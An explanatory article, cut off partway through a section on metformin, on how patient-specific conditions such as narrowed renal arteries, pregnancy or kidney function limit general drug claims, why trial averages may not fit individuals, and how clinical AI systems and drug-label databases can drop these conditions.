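# Applicability conditions for medical claims: contraindications, comorbidities and disease stage in clinical AI

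## What it means for a medical claim to apply to a patient

Most medical knowledge comes in general statements, for example that a drug treats a disease or a scan detects one. These statements describe the typical patient, so they can be true and still be wrong advice for a particular person, who may have a second disease or take a drug that interacts badly with the new one. Doctors routinely adjust for this. The adjustment is harder for clinical AI (software that answers medical questions or supports decisions about patients) because the general statement and the facts that limit it are usually in different places.

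*Condition-Gated Reasoning for Context-Dependent Biomedical Question Answering* (Parekh, Kweon and colleagues, 2026) uses a made-up patient to introduce its work on testing AI systems. The patient is 68 and has high blood pressure (hypertension) and narrowing of the arteries to both kidneys (the renal arteries). Lisinopril is a common first drug for high blood pressure, but it may be unsafe for this patient, and amlodipine is the better choice.

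The reason is how kidneys maintain filtration. Blood enters each of the kidney's tiny filters through one small vessel and leaves through another, and the pressure between them pushes fluid through the filter. When the renal arteries narrow, blood reaches the filters at lower pressure. The hormone angiotensin II then keeps filtration going by tightening the outgoing vessel. Lisinopril, an ACE inhibitor, stops the body from making angiotensin II. In most people this only lowers blood pressure, but in this patient it also relaxes the outgoing vessel, and filtration drops abruptly. According to GPnotebook's *Renal damage and ACE inhibitor use in renal artery stenosis*, the loss usually reverses once the patient stops the drug. Someone with only one narrowed artery has a second kidney in reserve. Amlodipine, a calcium channel blocker, relaxes blood vessels without stopping angiotensin II production.

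Douvris, Jegatheswaran and colleagues (2021), in *Page kidney*, describe a real patient close to this one, a 69-year-old woman with narrowing on both sides. Her doctors started amlodipine together with a small dose of perindopril, another ACE inhibitor. Her blood pressure improved. But her creatinine, a waste product that builds up in the blood when the kidneys filter less, rose from 110 to 155 micromoles per litre, and it came back down when the doctors stopped perindopril. Later attempts to restart an ACE inhibitor, a diuretic or both went the same way: better blood pressure at once, and rapidly worsening kidneys. So the statement that these drugs lower blood pressure seems to have been true even of her. It just wasn't a good enough reason to give her one. (Amlodipine did not solve her problem either. Her pressure stayed high on it and two further drugs, and her doctors went on to stent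 one of the arteries.)

Parekh and colleagues treat renal artery narrowing as a plain contraindication, a circumstance that rules a drug out because its risk outweighs any likely benefit. Clinical sources vary in how strongly they warn against ACE inhibitors and related drugs for these patients. *Essential points from evidence-based clinical practice guideline for chronic kidney disease 2023*, a summary of a Japanese guideline, generally advises against these drugs when doctors suspect narrowing on both sides. AMBOSS's *Renin angiotensin aldosterone system inhibitors* lists narrowing as a relative contraindication, which a doctor can override. The US label for lisinopril, as reproduced in the drug database DrugCentral, refers readers to its warnings and precautions. Gunawardena (2021), in *Atherosclerotic Renal Artery Stenosis*, advises caution and regular kidney tests, and adds that ACE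 inhibitors appear to help people with narrowed renal arteries live longer.

The evidence for that last point is observational. One of the larger studies tabulated in *A Non-Coronary, Peripheral Arterial Atherosclerotic Disease (Carotid, Renal, Lower Limb)* followed 3,570 people over 65 in Ontario with renal artery disease. Those on ACE inhibitors or related drugs had about a 30% lower risk of death or a major cardiovascular event. Doctors may well have avoided giving the drugs to patients with the most fragile kidneys, which would make the drugs look more beneficial than they are, and the figure is for renal artery disease in general. Still, the result suggests that a blanket "never" would be too strong.

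### General claims and applicability conditions

"Lisinopril treats high blood pressure" is a general claim, meaning a medical statement that is correct for the typical patient and serves as the default. An applicability condition is a fact about the patient or the situation that must hold, or must not hold, for a general claim to be right for that patient. For this claim, the condition is that the patient does not have narrowing in both renal arteries. Whether the claim is true in general is a separate question from whether it holds for a particular patient.

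Parekh and colleagues check that a condition is what changes the answer by requiring three things. The default answer must be correct in ordinary cases, the different answer must be correct because of the condition, and removing the condition must make the default correct again. For example, lisinopril would be a reasonable choice again if the arteries were wide open.

The default can have conditions of its own. In the United States, the American College of Cardiology's *High Blood Pressure Focus of New ACC/AHA Guideline* (2025) lists certain diuretics, amlodipine-type calcium channel blockers, and ACE inhibitors or the closely related ARBs as first-line drugs, so lisinopril is one of several usual first choices. The British guidance reproduced by Primary Care Notebook depends on age. Most people under 55 start on an ACE inhibitor or an ARB, while people of 55 or over without type 2 diabetes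 start on a calcium channel blocker. The example therefore works best if the doctor is American, because a British 68-year-old without diabetes would get something like amlodipine first, whatever the state of the renal arteries.

### False, outdated, invented, or just not for this patient

A claim that doesn't apply to a patient differs from a claim that is false, and detecting each requires a different check. For example, "Lisinopril reopens narrowed renal arteries" is false for every patient, and a textbook is enough to refute it.

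New evidence can narrow a general medical claim so that it applies only to certain patients. Gunawardena describes nonrandomised studies from the 1990s in which procedures to widen the renal artery appeared to improve blood pressure control and stabilise kidney function. Randomised trials later contradicted these findings. In the CORAL trial, 947 patients received either a stent plus drugs or drugs alone, and the stent brought no significant benefit. Gunawardena also cites a series of 39 patients with severe narrowing and repeated episodes of heart failure with fluid on the lungs. After stenting, 77% of them needed no further hospital admission for heart failure. The series had no comparison group, but European guidelines still allow the procedure for such patients.

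Applicability conditions also go out of date. Doctors used to limit gadolinium, a contrast agent for MRI scans, in people with very poor kidney function because of the risk of a rare but serious skin and tissue disease. Bendagiri Matam, Chand and colleagues (2025), in *A Literature Review of Renal Artery Stenosis*, report that newer gadolinium agents carry a low risk even in people with chronic kidney disease. A system that still enforced the old restriction would withhold a useful scan.

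An invented claim, such as a description of a shadow that is not on the scan, has no basis. *Visual Large Language Models in Radiology*, an evaluation of models including ChatGPT-4o and Gemini 2.0, gives an idea of how convincing such text can be. Its reviewers judged 70.2% of the models' image descriptions plausible given the diagnosis the model had named, whether or not the described findings were present. The diagnoses were right in only 10.6% of cases, or 24.0% when the models also received some clinical context. Newer systems have since replaced these models, so the percentages may not apply to current ones.

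The claim "Lisinopril is a first-line treatment for high blood pressure" is correct, current and easy to cite, so checking a textbook, searching for newer trials or asking for the source would not reveal a problem. Only the patient's record can show that the claim does not apply to that patient.

### Kinds of condition

Facts of many sorts can act as applicability conditions. Lisinopril alone supplies examples of several.

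- Other diseases (comorbidities): bulimia rules out the antidepressant bupropion, which makes seizures more likely, in an example from Parekh and colleagues.
- Organ function: the label text in PrescriberPoint's *Get your patient on Lisinopril* halves the starting dose when creatinine clearance, a measure of kidney filtering, is between 10 and 30 mL per minute.
- Disease stage: according to the American Medical Association's *New BP guideline*, low-risk patients with stage 1 hypertension begin with lifestyle changes alone, and most with stage 2 begin on two drugs.
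- Age and pregnancy: lisinopril has approval for hypertension from age six, and its label carries a boxed warning to stop it as soon as possible once pregnancy is detected.
- Other drugs: anti-inflammatory painkillers taken with lisinopril can damage the kidneys in elderly or dehydrated patients.
- Genes: ACE inhibitors are off limits to people who lack C1 esterase inhibitor, usually an inherited deficiency, because of the risk of dangerous swelling.
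- The patient's goals: Pharmacy Times (2026) describes renal denervation, a procedure on the nerves around the renal arteries, as a decision to share with the patient and fit to the patient's expectations.
- The care setting: Li, Reis and colleagues (2025), in *One Patient, Many Contexts*, cite isoniazid, which the World Health Organization recommends for preventing tuberculosis in people with HIV where tuberculosis is common.

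Some applicability conditions rule out a treatment, some change the dose, and some only change which option comes first. Several can apply to the same patient at once.

### How a condition drops out of an AI system's answer

A language model is an AI system trained on text that builds an answer piece by piece, each piece a likely continuation of what came before. Sentences that pair lisinopril with high blood pressure are very common in medical writing. Sentences that add "unless both renal arteries are narrowed" are presumably much rarer, so the likely continuation is the general claim. The model may still have learned the exception and may state it correctly when someone asks about it directly.

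A common aid is retrieval, which means fetching documents and giving them to the language model before it answers. This helps with outdated and invented claims because the model has a real text to draw on, but it helps less with the conditions under which a claim applies. Retrieval may return a page on treating hypertension without one on renal artery disease. Even when it returns both, such passages often describe treatments and contraindications in isolation, as Parekh and colleagues point out, without explaining how they combine in one patient. The model may also ignore the text it is given. In *HealthContradict*, a test of how models handle conflicting medical text, the general-purpose model Llama 3.1-8B kept a wrong answer despite being shown correct text in 66.5% of cases, and a medical model built on it did so in 38.3%. Both are small open models, so these rates may not hold for the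 strongest current systems.

A knowledge graph stores facts as links between entities. For example, "treats" links might connect both lisinopril and amlodipine to hypertension, which makes the two drugs look interchangeable. Adding a "contraindicated in" link from lisinopril to narrowing of both renal arteries records the missing fact, but it doesn't make lisinopril's "treats" link depend on that fact. A program that starts at hypertension and follows the "treats" links still reaches lisinopril.

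Whichever route the answer takes, the doctor or patient gets a smooth paragraph that shows no sign of an omission. A pharmacist might well spot a wrong dose, but "Lisinopril is a well-established first-line treatment, usually started at 10 mg once a day" contains nothing to correct. The reader would have to think of the renal arteries unprompted, and readers who can be relied on to do that have less need of the answer.

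Test results loosely support this. Stanford Medicine's *Clinical AI has boomed* (2026) summarises studies from 2025 in which models did worse when they had to ask follow-up questions, work with incomplete information or revise a decision as details emerged. In another experiment, researchers rewrote multiple-choice questions so that the right answer became "none of the other answers". The questions required the same reasoning, but accuracy fell, in some cases by more than a third, which suggests that the models had been relying on familiar pairings of question and answer. Medical Economics' *Medical AI scores high on exams but stumbles on real patient care* (2026) reports that top models reached 44.8% on BRIDGE, a benchmark built from real clinical text, compared with about 92% on medical exams. None of these studies isolates the effect of missing conditions, and models can score poorly on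 messy hospital notes for many other reasons.

### Contextual errors

*Scaling medical AI across clinical contexts* (Li et al., *Nature Medicine*, 2026) defines contextual errors as "outputs that appear plausible but miss critical patient or situational information". Recommending lisinopril to the 68-year-old would be one. The term also covers missing non-biological information. In one of the paper's cases, a patient who never followed up a referral to a cancer specialist arrives at the emergency department with severe symptoms. Reminding the patient to book the appointment is a contextual error if the clinic is hours away and the patient has no transport or childcare.

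They trace these errors to two main causes. The first is that developers train a model on data from one hospital, region or population, and people then use it elsewhere. The second is that much of the training material consists of general literature, benchmark questions and narrow tasks, which leave out most of the complications of real care. Li and colleagues doubt that the usual fixes will scale. Fine-tuning, which means further training on examples of a specific task, needs curated data for each new setting and can make a model worse at other tasks. Careful prompting takes expertise and time, and an emergency doctor may have little time to spare. Retrieval works only if the document collection includes good documents about similar patients, which is least likely for groups that medical research has neglected.

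They propose context switching, in which a model adjusts its reasoning to the specialty, population, care setting and available data when it answers, without retraining. They describe this as applying existing knowledge flexibly rather than acquiring more. It could involve a controller that calls on specialised sub-models as the case requires, or a model that detects missing information and asks the user for it. They also want training data that record context, and tests that check whether a model changes its answer when the context changes.

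In this perspective article, Li and colleagues argue for a direction of research. They did not measure how often contextual errors occur or test whether context switching would reduce them. Some of their proposals are also open to question. For the patient who never reached the cancer specialist, they suggest a chatbot that monitors symptoms at home and shares the conversations with the medical team. That might be useful, but the patient still hasn't seen a specialist.

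A model can adjust only to context that somebody has supplied. Narrowed renal arteries often cause no symptoms. According to a figure cited by Bendagiri Matam and colleagues, 6.8% of people over 65 without symptoms have a narrowing of at least half on ultrasound. Most people in this group have no reason to get a scan, and asking the user helps only if the user knows about the narrowing. Sometimes the first clue is that kidney function gets worse after the patient starts an ACE inhibitor, which Gunawardena includes among the reasons to suspect the disease.

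## Why an average result may not hold for an individual

General claims such as "lisinopril treats high blood pressure" rest largely on randomised controlled trials. In these trials, researchers randomly assign each participant to the treatment or to a comparison, often a placebo, and compare the two groups. If the trial is large and well run, a difference between the groups is strong evidence that the treatment caused it. But that difference is an average over the participants, who usually don't include the patient a doctor is treating.

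### What a trial establishes

In *A philosopher's view of the long road from RCTs to effectiveness*, Cartwright (2011) describes an ideal trial as one in which the two groups are alike in everything that affects the outcome except the treatment. If the outcome is then more common in the treated group, the treatment must have caused it in some of those people. Cartwright calls this an "it-works-somewhere" claim. It doesn't establish which participants benefited, or whether anyone else would.

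Cartwright (2012), in *Will This Policy Work for You?*, puts the point as an equation for the outcome Y in a person u:

Y(u) = a(u) + b(u)X(u) + W(u)

A person's outcome can be written as a + bX + W, where X is the treatment, b sets how much the treatment contributes in that person, W is the sum of other causes that act separately from it, and a is a background term. Random assignment should make a, b and W average out the same in both groups, so subtracting one group's average outcome from the other's leaves only the average of b multiplied by the difference in treatment. Many different mixes of individual responses can give the same average. A mean fall of 10 points in blood pressure could come from a 10-point fall in everyone, or from a 20-point fall in half the participants and no response in the rest. In the usual design each participant is in only one group, so nobody sees how the same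 person would have done in the other.

The word "randomised" can also mislead readers about who is in a trial. *Interpreting Randomized Controlled Trials*, a review of the statistics behind trials, distinguishes random assignment from random sampling. Participants are assigned to treatments at random, but they are the people who happened to come to the clinic and met the entry criteria, not a random sample of all patients with the disease. Applying the result to other patients requires assuming that the difference between treatments also holds for them.

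### The premises needed to apply a result

Cartwright breaks that assumption into parts. The first three premises below paraphrase her argument as quoted in *Causal inference and random trials* (2013), and the last comes from her 2011 article.

1. The treatment worked in the trial.
2. The same causal principle governs the outcome in the trial and in the new setting.
3. The other factors that the treatment needs in order to work are present in at least some people in the new setting.
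4. Nothing in the new setting is strong enough to overwhelm the effect.

A trial supports only the premise that the treatment worked in that trial. Concluding that it will work elsewhere requires other premises, which need evidence from outside the trial. If the conclusion is about a single patient, those premises have to be true of that patient.

Sometimes it is easy to accept that the conditions an intervention needs are present. Cartwright's example is the Heimlich manoeuvre, which relies on anatomy that almost everyone shares, though swelling from disease can stop it from working. In other cases, an intervention that seems to succeed in one place fails in another. A nutrition programme in the Indian state of Tamil Nadu, built around teaching mothers how to feed their children, appeared to reduce malnutrition. A project in Bangladesh copied it, but after six years malnutrition was as common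 in the project's areas as outside them, even though caregivers there knew more about feeding children. The teaching had worked to some extent, but something else the programme needed was presumably missing.

The premises also have to hold separately for each outcome that matters. In the woman with two narrowed renal arteries, they held for the effect of ACE inhibitors on blood pressure but not for the effect on her kidneys. A trial that measured only blood pressure would not have revealed the risk to her kidneys.

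Cartwright finds the standard advice, to check whether new patients resemble those in the trial, hard to follow. Researchers run trials precisely when they don't know all the factors that matter, so they can't say which resemblances count. She puts more weight on understanding why a treatment works. For ACE inhibitors, the role of angiotensin II explains both the usual benefit and the exception. Such reasoning can also go wrong, as the CORAL trial of renal artery stents showed. Cartwright concedes that there is no explicit method for establishing this kind of knowledge, even in physics.

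### What differs between a trial and ordinary care

External validity is the extent to which a trial's result holds for patients outside it. *Factors That Can Affect the External Validity of Randomised Controlled Trials* (Rothwell, 2006) reviews factors that can limit it, several of which have little to do with the patient's body.

An operation's benefit can depend on the surgeon. The ACAS trial tested an operation to clear a narrowed neck artery in people without symptoms. It accepted only surgeons with excellent safety records and at first rejected 40% of applicants. In 46 case series published over the next five years, deaths from the operation were eight times as common as in the trial. Much of the trial's benefit came from its low operative risk, so a patient with an ordinary surgeon could not count on the same result. Delay also matters for people with recent symptoms, because surgery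 prevents strokes only if it comes soon after the symptoms. In a European trial of the operation in such patients, the median delay before they entered the trial was over two months in the United Kingdom and three weeks in Belgium and Holland, and the benefit differed greatly between fast and slow centres.

Trials also select patients in ways that aren't stated in their entry criteria. Most trials of new blood pressure drugs take place in hospital clinics, which manage fewer than 10% of people with high blood pressure. Some trials begin with a run-in period and drop the people who do badly during it. A trial of tacrine, a drug for Alzheimer's disease, started with 632 patients and carried forward only the 215 who had measurably improved on the drug, so its main phase couldn't show whether tacrine helps patients in general.

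Patients whose recorded characteristics are similar can still face very different risks from the same treatment. Rothwell compares two trials of warfarin, a blood thinner, for preventing further strokes. The patients in only one trial had atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, but the two groups' recorded characteristics were otherwise fairly similar. Bleeding inside the skull was 19 times as frequent in the trial without atrial fibrillation, even after adjustment for those characteristics and for how strongly the drug thinned the blood. A system that matched a new patient to these trials by age, sex and medical history could easily use the wrong bleeding risk.

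Many of the known conditions are then left out as the result passes from one document to the next. Rothwell cites a review of trials that led to clinical alerts, which are short notices to doctors from the US National Institutes of Health. The trials had an average of 31 eligibility criteria. The main trial reports listed 63% of them, and the alerts listed 19%, or about six. A doctor or a language model working from the alert could not recover the rest.

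### How many patients trials leave out

He, Morales and Guthrie (2020), in *Exclusion rates in randomized controlled trials of treatments for physical conditions*, found 50 studies that had applied trials' entry criteria to ordinary patients with the same disease. The studies covered 305 trials and 31 conditions. The median trial would have excluded 77.1% of patients, and half of the trials would have excluded between 55.5% and 89.0%. The median was 83.0% for high blood pressure, 96.0% for asthma and 34.9% for atrial fibrillation. Where the studies stated which criteria they had applied, the most common were disease severity, other diseases and age.

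The percentage of patients excluded depends a good deal on which patients researchers use for comparison. Five studies of the same atrial fibrillation trial, ARISTOTLE, gave estimates from 32.3% to 71.1%. When several estimates were available, He and colleagues used the lowest. The studies they judged least prone to bias found less exclusion, 59.9% on average. But most studies applied only some of the trial criteria, which makes their estimates too low. Most trials probably do exclude most patients, but the 77% figure is imprecise.

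*Exclusion criteria in clinical trials of treatments for neuropathic pain*, a 2026 analysis of trials for pain caused by nerve damage, found that 86.4% of the trials excluded people with other medical conditions. Newer trials excluded about as many people as older ones.

Written eligibility criteria may not be the main reason trial participants differ from other patients. *Participant characteristics and exclusion from phase 3/4 industry funded trials* (Lees, Crowther and colleagues, 2024) covers 72,178 people screened for 52 trials. About a third failed screening, but people with more diseases were no more likely to fail, and if anything slightly less likely. Lees and colleagues acknowledge that the records of people who failed may be incomplete. Earlier work by the same team had found that trial participants were younger and had fewer diseases than patients in the community, so much of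 the selection may happen before screening, when staff decide whom to invite. If so, a patient who meets every published criterion might still be unlike the people who took part.

As He and colleagues point out, excluding patients from a trial matters only if the benefits or harms differ between the people let in and the people kept out, so a high exclusion rate does not by itself show that a result fails to apply. *A literature review on the representativeness of randomized controlled trial samples* (Kennedy-Martin, Curtis and colleagues, 2015) covered 52 studies in heart disease, mental health and cancer. In 37 of them, the researchers concluded that trial participants were unrepresentative or that the differences might affect how far the results applied. They based these judgements mostly on who the patients were, not on how they responded to treatment. One heart attack study found that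 at least 84.5% of patients would have been ineligible, but Kennedy-Martin and colleagues still classed its conclusion as "similar".

### The same relative effect, opposite advice

A treatment can have the same relative benefit for two people and still be right for only one of them, because their baseline risk (the chance of the bad outcome without treatment) can differ. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a drug cuts the risk of stroke by 25% and causes another serious harm in 1% of those who take it, or in 6% of frail patients.

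| Invented patient | Stroke risk untreated | Stroke risk treated | Benefit | Harm | Net result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| High risk | 20% | 15% | 5 points | 1 point | gain of 4 points |
| Low risk | 2% | 1.5% | 0.5 points | 1 point | loss of 0.5 points |
| High risk, frail | 20% | 15% | 5 points | 6 points | loss of 1 point |

Among 1,000 high-risk patients who are not frail, the drug prevents 50 strokes and seriously harms 10 people. Among 1,000 low-risk patients, it prevents 5 strokes and seriously harms 10 people. The claim "This drug cuts the risk of stroke by a quarter" is true for every group in the table, but it is a good reason to take the drug only for high-risk patients who are not frail.

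If r is the relative reduction, p the baseline risk and h the risk of harm, the net gain is r × p − h. The benefit equals the harm when p = h/r, which is 1% divided by 25%, or 4%. Patients with a lower baseline risk are, on average, better off without the drug. This assumes that the harm is as bad as a stroke. For a patient who thinks it half as bad, the threshold is 2%, so the threshold depends on the patient's values as well as on biology.

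Real treatments show the same pattern. He and colleagues cite estimates for ACE inhibitors used to prevent kidney failure in people with chronic kidney disease. Based on the trials, doctors would need to treat between 9 and 25 people for about three years to prevent one case. In ordinary patients the estimate is more than 100, because their kidneys are less likely to fail and they are more likely to die of something else first. Harms can grow at the same time. Among people taking aspirin after a stroke or a similar event, fatal bleeding is about five times as common over the age of 75 as in younger patients.

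### The case for assuming that results apply

Taken far enough, these objections would stop doctors from using any trial, since every patient differs from the participants in some way. Despite his criticisms, Rothwell advises assuming that results apply "unless there are specific reasons to put this assumption into significant doubt" (quoted in Pearce, Raman and Turner, 2015, *Randomised trials in context*). The same paper reports a reply to Cartwright by Petticrew and Chalmers, who accept that applying a trial may require other evidence but point out that doctors may well already have it.

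Supporters of this presumption argue that relative effects seldom vary much between groups of patients, even when absolute effects vary a lot. They can add that apparent exceptions are often due to chance. In ISIS-1, a large heart attack trial, the benefit was four times as great in patients born under Scorpio. In its successor, ISIS-2, patients born under Gemini or Libra did slightly worse with the treatment. These results are easy to dismiss because they involve star signs, but a similar result for women or for people with diabetes would look real. If a treatment works the same in everyone and researchers run twelve independent tests for subgroup differences at the usual 5% threshold, the chance of at least one false positive is about 46%.

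*Core GRADE 3* (2025), part of a guide for people who rate medical evidence, describes how to judge whether a difference in effect between patient groups is real. Raters check whether the comparison was made within trials, since patients in separate trials differ in many other ways. They also check whether a statistical test supports a difference between the groups, and whether researchers named a few suspected differences in advance, including their direction.

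Treweek and Zwarenstein (2009), in *Making trials matter*, argue that an average is usually the best available estimate for an individual. Researchers know much more about what makes a disease worse than about what changes the response to treatment, and few of the known factors are both powerful and common. But this argument is about averages from unselected patients with the disease, so it does not justify relying on an average from a narrow trial. Broad trials are possible. GISSI-1, a trial of clot-dissolving treatment, enrolled 90% of patients who reached hospital within 12 hours of a definite heart attack and had no contraindications. Even that trial could not show what happens to patients with contraindications.

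The presumption also covers only the relative effect. A doctor still has to apply that effect to the patient's baseline risk and weigh the resulting benefit against the patient's risk of harm. The low-risk patient in the table should decline the drug even if the presumption is correct.

Sometimes the relative effect changes too. For example, the closer a trial is to the equator, the less the BCG vaccine protects against tuberculosis. In *Core GRADE 5*, Guyatt (2025) recommends that when patients differ substantially from those studied, evidence raters judge how likely the size of the effect is to differ. The more likely a difference is, the stronger the case for lowering their certainty. This seems better than simply accepting or rejecting a result, provided that somebody makes the judgement. In *A Digital Tool for Clinical Evidence–Driven Guideline Development*, Mumtaz, McMinn and colleagues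 (2025) observe that guideline developers mostly write about one disease at a time and assume that results carry over more often than they check. Their tool lets developers enter a trial's criteria and compare eligible with ineligible patients in the records of 1.17 million people in the United Kingdom. It can show differences in age, other diseases and death rates, but not whether the treatment works differently in the ineligible patients.

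The presumption is weakest when nobody has looked for a reason to doubt it. Treweek and Zwarenstein describe the VIGOR trial of rofecoxib (Vioxx), a painkiller meant to be gentler on the stomach. The trial excluded people with recent heart trouble or strokes and people taking aspirin, and followed patients for an average of eight months. Patients on rofecoxib still had more cardiovascular events than those on the comparison drug, naproxen, but the explanation at the time was that naproxen protected the heart. Only a later trial, with longer follow-up and some patients at higher risk, made the danger clear, and rofecoxib came off the market.

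## Contraindications, warnings and cautions

Some patients are missing from trials because researchers expected the drug to harm them, and others because nobody got round to studying them. Only expected harm is a reason to forbid the drug. Regulators and manufacturers record such judgements in the drug label, the prescribing document that a regulator approves. It lists risks under legally defined headings.

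### The legal definitions

In the United States, the Code of Federal Regulations' *21 CFR § 201.57* (2017) sets out what each part of a prescription drug's label must contain. It reserves the contraindications section for situations where the risk "clearly outweighs any possible therapeutic benefit", which can arise from the patient's age, sex, other treatment or disease. Manufacturers may list only known hazards. For example, they may not list allergy if nobody has seen a severe allergic reaction to the drug. If a drug has no known contraindications, the section contains only the word "None". eCFR's *Title 21* (2026), the continuously updated online edition, still listed the rule in July 2026.

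The next section, warnings and precautions, covers significant side effects and other hazards, the limits they place on use, and what to do if they occur. Its standard of evidence is lower, so manufacturers must add a warning as soon as there is reasonable evidence that the drug causes the harm, even if this isn't yet certain.

The FDA, the US drug regulator, can also require a boxed warning at the top of a drug's label. The box may contain a contraindication or a serious warning, particularly one about a risk of death or serious injury. RAPS's *Pharmaceutical Labeling in the US* also includes serious reactions that doctors can prevent or make milder. The box therefore marks how serious a harm is, but readers have to check further down the label to learn whether the drug is forbidden or only risky. Missing a boxed warning can be a grave error in either case. For example, IBM's Watson for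 Oncology suggested the cancer drug bevacizumab, which had a boxed warning about bleeding, for a test patient with severe bleeding.

The European equivalent of the label is the summary of product characteristics (SmPC), and Britain uses the same format. The European Commission's *A Guideline on Summary of Product Characteristics (SmPC)* (2009) reserves section 4.3 for situations in which the medicine "must not be given for safety reasons". Section 4.4 holds warnings and precautions, including cases where the drug is acceptable as long as the doctor takes certain steps, such as ordering monthly liver tests.

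Under the guideline, a group that researchers excluded from trials because the drug would be unsafe for them belongs in section 4.3. A group that researchers simply never studied normally belongs in section 4.4, because a lack of data alone should not lead to a contraindication. The exception is when experts can predict harm. For example, if a drug leaves the body through the kidneys and its toxic dose is close to its effective dose, it is likely to harm people with kidney failure, even if no one has tested it on them.

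The European guideline also accepts "strong theoretical reasons" for ruling out a combination of medicines, while the American rule excludes theoretical possibilities. Two regulators with the same evidence could therefore put the same combination under different headings.

Software that reads only the contraindications section of a drug label will miss many applicability conditions. The American labeling rule puts some in the indications section (for example, that a drug works only in mild disease) and others in the dosage section. *LABEL* (Rayeed, Stewart and Ma, 2026), a study of how often texts mention drugs' benefits and risks, searched both whole labels and the contraindications section alone.

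### Absolute and relative contraindications

Doctors distinguish two kinds of contraindication. An absolute contraindication rules out a treatment whatever benefit the doctor expects. A relative contraindication raises the risk enough that the doctor needs a good reason to go ahead. The legal definitions describe the absolute kind, so relative contraindications tend to appear among the warnings.

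Previous angioedema from an ACE inhibitor is a clear example of an absolute contraindication to taking any drug in that class. Angioedema is a swelling that can affect the tongue and throat, block the airway and occasionally kill. It can start months or years into treatment, so a few weeks of observation can't rule it out. Since many other blood pressure drugs exist, it is hard to think of a benefit that would justify the risk of taking another ACE inhibitor.

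Whether a doctor should prescribe a drug despite a relative contraindication depends on the alternatives. Suppose, using invented numbers, that lisinopril and amlodipine would each prevent 5 strokes per 100 patients with narrowed renal arteries, but lisinopril would also cause 3 cases of serious kidney damage. If each event counts equally, amlodipine is the better choice, with a net gain of 5 compared with 2 for lisinopril. Now suppose the patients also have heart failure, and lisinopril would prevent 6 hospital admissions that amlodipine would not. Lisinopril's net gain rises to 8, and it becomes the better choice even though the risk to the kidneys is the same.

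The risk also depends on monitoring. The loss of kidney function is usually reversible, so a doctor can prevent much of the damage by repeating the blood tests soon after the patient starts the drug, but should count the full risk if the patient is unlikely to come back for them. A relative contraindication can also become absolute for a particular patient, for instance if their kidney function has already collapsed on a similar drug.

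### Lisinopril on different labels

RemedyRepack's *Lisinopril tablets, for oral use* (2026) is a current US label, dated 9 February. Its contraindications section lists past angioedema or allergy linked to ACE inhibitors, angioedema that is hereditary or has no known cause, and combinations with two other kinds of drug. The section does not list pregnancy or renal artery stenosis (narrowed renal arteries).

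Pregnancy is covered by a boxed warning to stop the drug and by an entry under warnings and precautions, because drugs of this kind can injure or kill the fetus. Renal artery stenosis appears only under warnings and precautions, in a list of conditions that may put patients at particular risk of acute kidney failure. Doctors should monitor kidney function and consider withholding the drug if kidney function falls significantly. The text doesn't distinguish between narrowing of one renal artery and narrowing of both.

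The highlights, a one-page summary at the front of the label, do not mention renal artery stenosis. The corresponding line advises only periodic checks of kidney function. The highlights also omit one of the contraindications, the combination with a neprilysin inhibitor (a type of heart failure drug). A retrieval system that fetched only the highlights would give a language model an official source that lacks the crucial condition.

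The counterpart from the UK regulator, the MHRA, is the *Summary of Product Characteristics* for Zestril, a brand of lisinopril. It lists the second and third trimesters of pregnancy as contraindications. The advice for the first trimester is under warnings: doctors should not start an ACE inhibitor during pregnancy, and should stop it immediately if a patient becomes pregnant. British and American doctors therefore receive much the same advice about pregnancy, but under different headings.

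The British text also lists renal artery stenosis under warnings, but its advice is more specific. For patients with narrowing in both renal arteries, or in the artery to their only kidney, doctors should start with a low dose under close supervision, stop any diuretic and check kidney function during the first weeks. The Irish text for the same brand, HPRA's *Summary of Product Characteristics* (2025), puts both conditions under the same headings as the British one.

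Prescribing information for other ACE inhibitors differs on narrowing (stenosis) of the renal arteries. The MHRA's *Summary of Product Characteristics* for ramipril lists significant narrowing of both renal arteries, or narrowing in a single working kidney, as a contraindication. The fosinopril text on Medthority, a website for healthcare professionals, lists "Renal artery stenosis" without qualification.

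| Label | Renal artery stenosis | Pregnancy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Lisinopril, United States | Warning | Boxed warning and warning |
| Lisinopril, United Kingdom and Ireland | Warning, if both sides or an only kidney | Contraindication in second and third trimesters, warning in the first |
| Ramipril, United Kingdom | Contraindication, if significant and on both sides or in a single working kidney | Contraindication in second and third trimesters, warning in the first |
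| Fosinopril | Contraindication, with no qualification | Contraindication in second and third trimesters |

The three drugs block the same enzyme, and the danger to the kidneys comes from blocking it. So it seems unlikely that narrowed arteries really rule out ramipril but only call for caution with lisinopril. The difference more likely reflects how and when each company and regulator wrote the text.

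### What a yes-or-no field loses

Suppose a developer builds a database with a "contraindicated" field and fills it from the contraindications section of each drug's label. For renal artery stenosis, the value is "yes" for ramipril but "no" for lisinopril, the same value lisinopril has for an unrelated condition such as hay fever. A program that uses this database to find a safe replacement for ramipril in a patient with two narrowed renal arteries could suggest lisinopril, which carries the same risk.

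The program returns "no" for pregnancy when it uses the American label, despite the boxed warning. With the British label, it returns "yes", but only if the developer ignores the trimester. If the program checks the trimester, it returns "no" for a woman who is eight weeks pregnant, although the same label advises doctors to stop the drug.

The developer could be more cautious and enter "yes" for every warning. The program would then treat narrowed renal arteries exactly like a history of angioedema, and it would lose the British instructions for starting the drug safely. It would also rule out lisinopril for some patients who, if the observational evidence from Ontario is right, might live longer on it. Labels contain so many warnings that such a program would reject many reasonable prescriptions. For example, the US lisinopril label names diabetes as a risk factor for high potassium, but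 many people with diabetes take ACE inhibitors.

Researchers sometimes merge contraindications and cautions. When Rayeed and colleagues checked whether a text supported a contraindication, they accepted both sentences saying that patients with the disease must not take the drug and sentences that only called for caution. This is reasonable for measuring how often a text mentions a risk, but it would be too coarse for deciding what to prescribe.

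### Metformin and kidney function

Some applicability conditions are a matter of degree, and regulators may change the threshold. Metformin, usually the first drug for type 2 diabetes, is an example. The kidneys remove it from the blood, so it can build up when they work poorly. The European Medicines Agency's *Assessment report* (2016) explains that this build-up can lead to lactic acidosis, a very rare excess of acid in the blood that is often fatal without prompt treatment.

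Metformin's US label had a kidney contraindication from the drug's approval in 1995. According to The Medical Letter (2016), the label ruled out metformin for women with a blood creatinine of 1.4 mg/dL or higher and men with 1.5 mg/dL or higher. These limits were based on a 1980s European calculation of the kidney function needed to clear about a full day's dose within one or two days.

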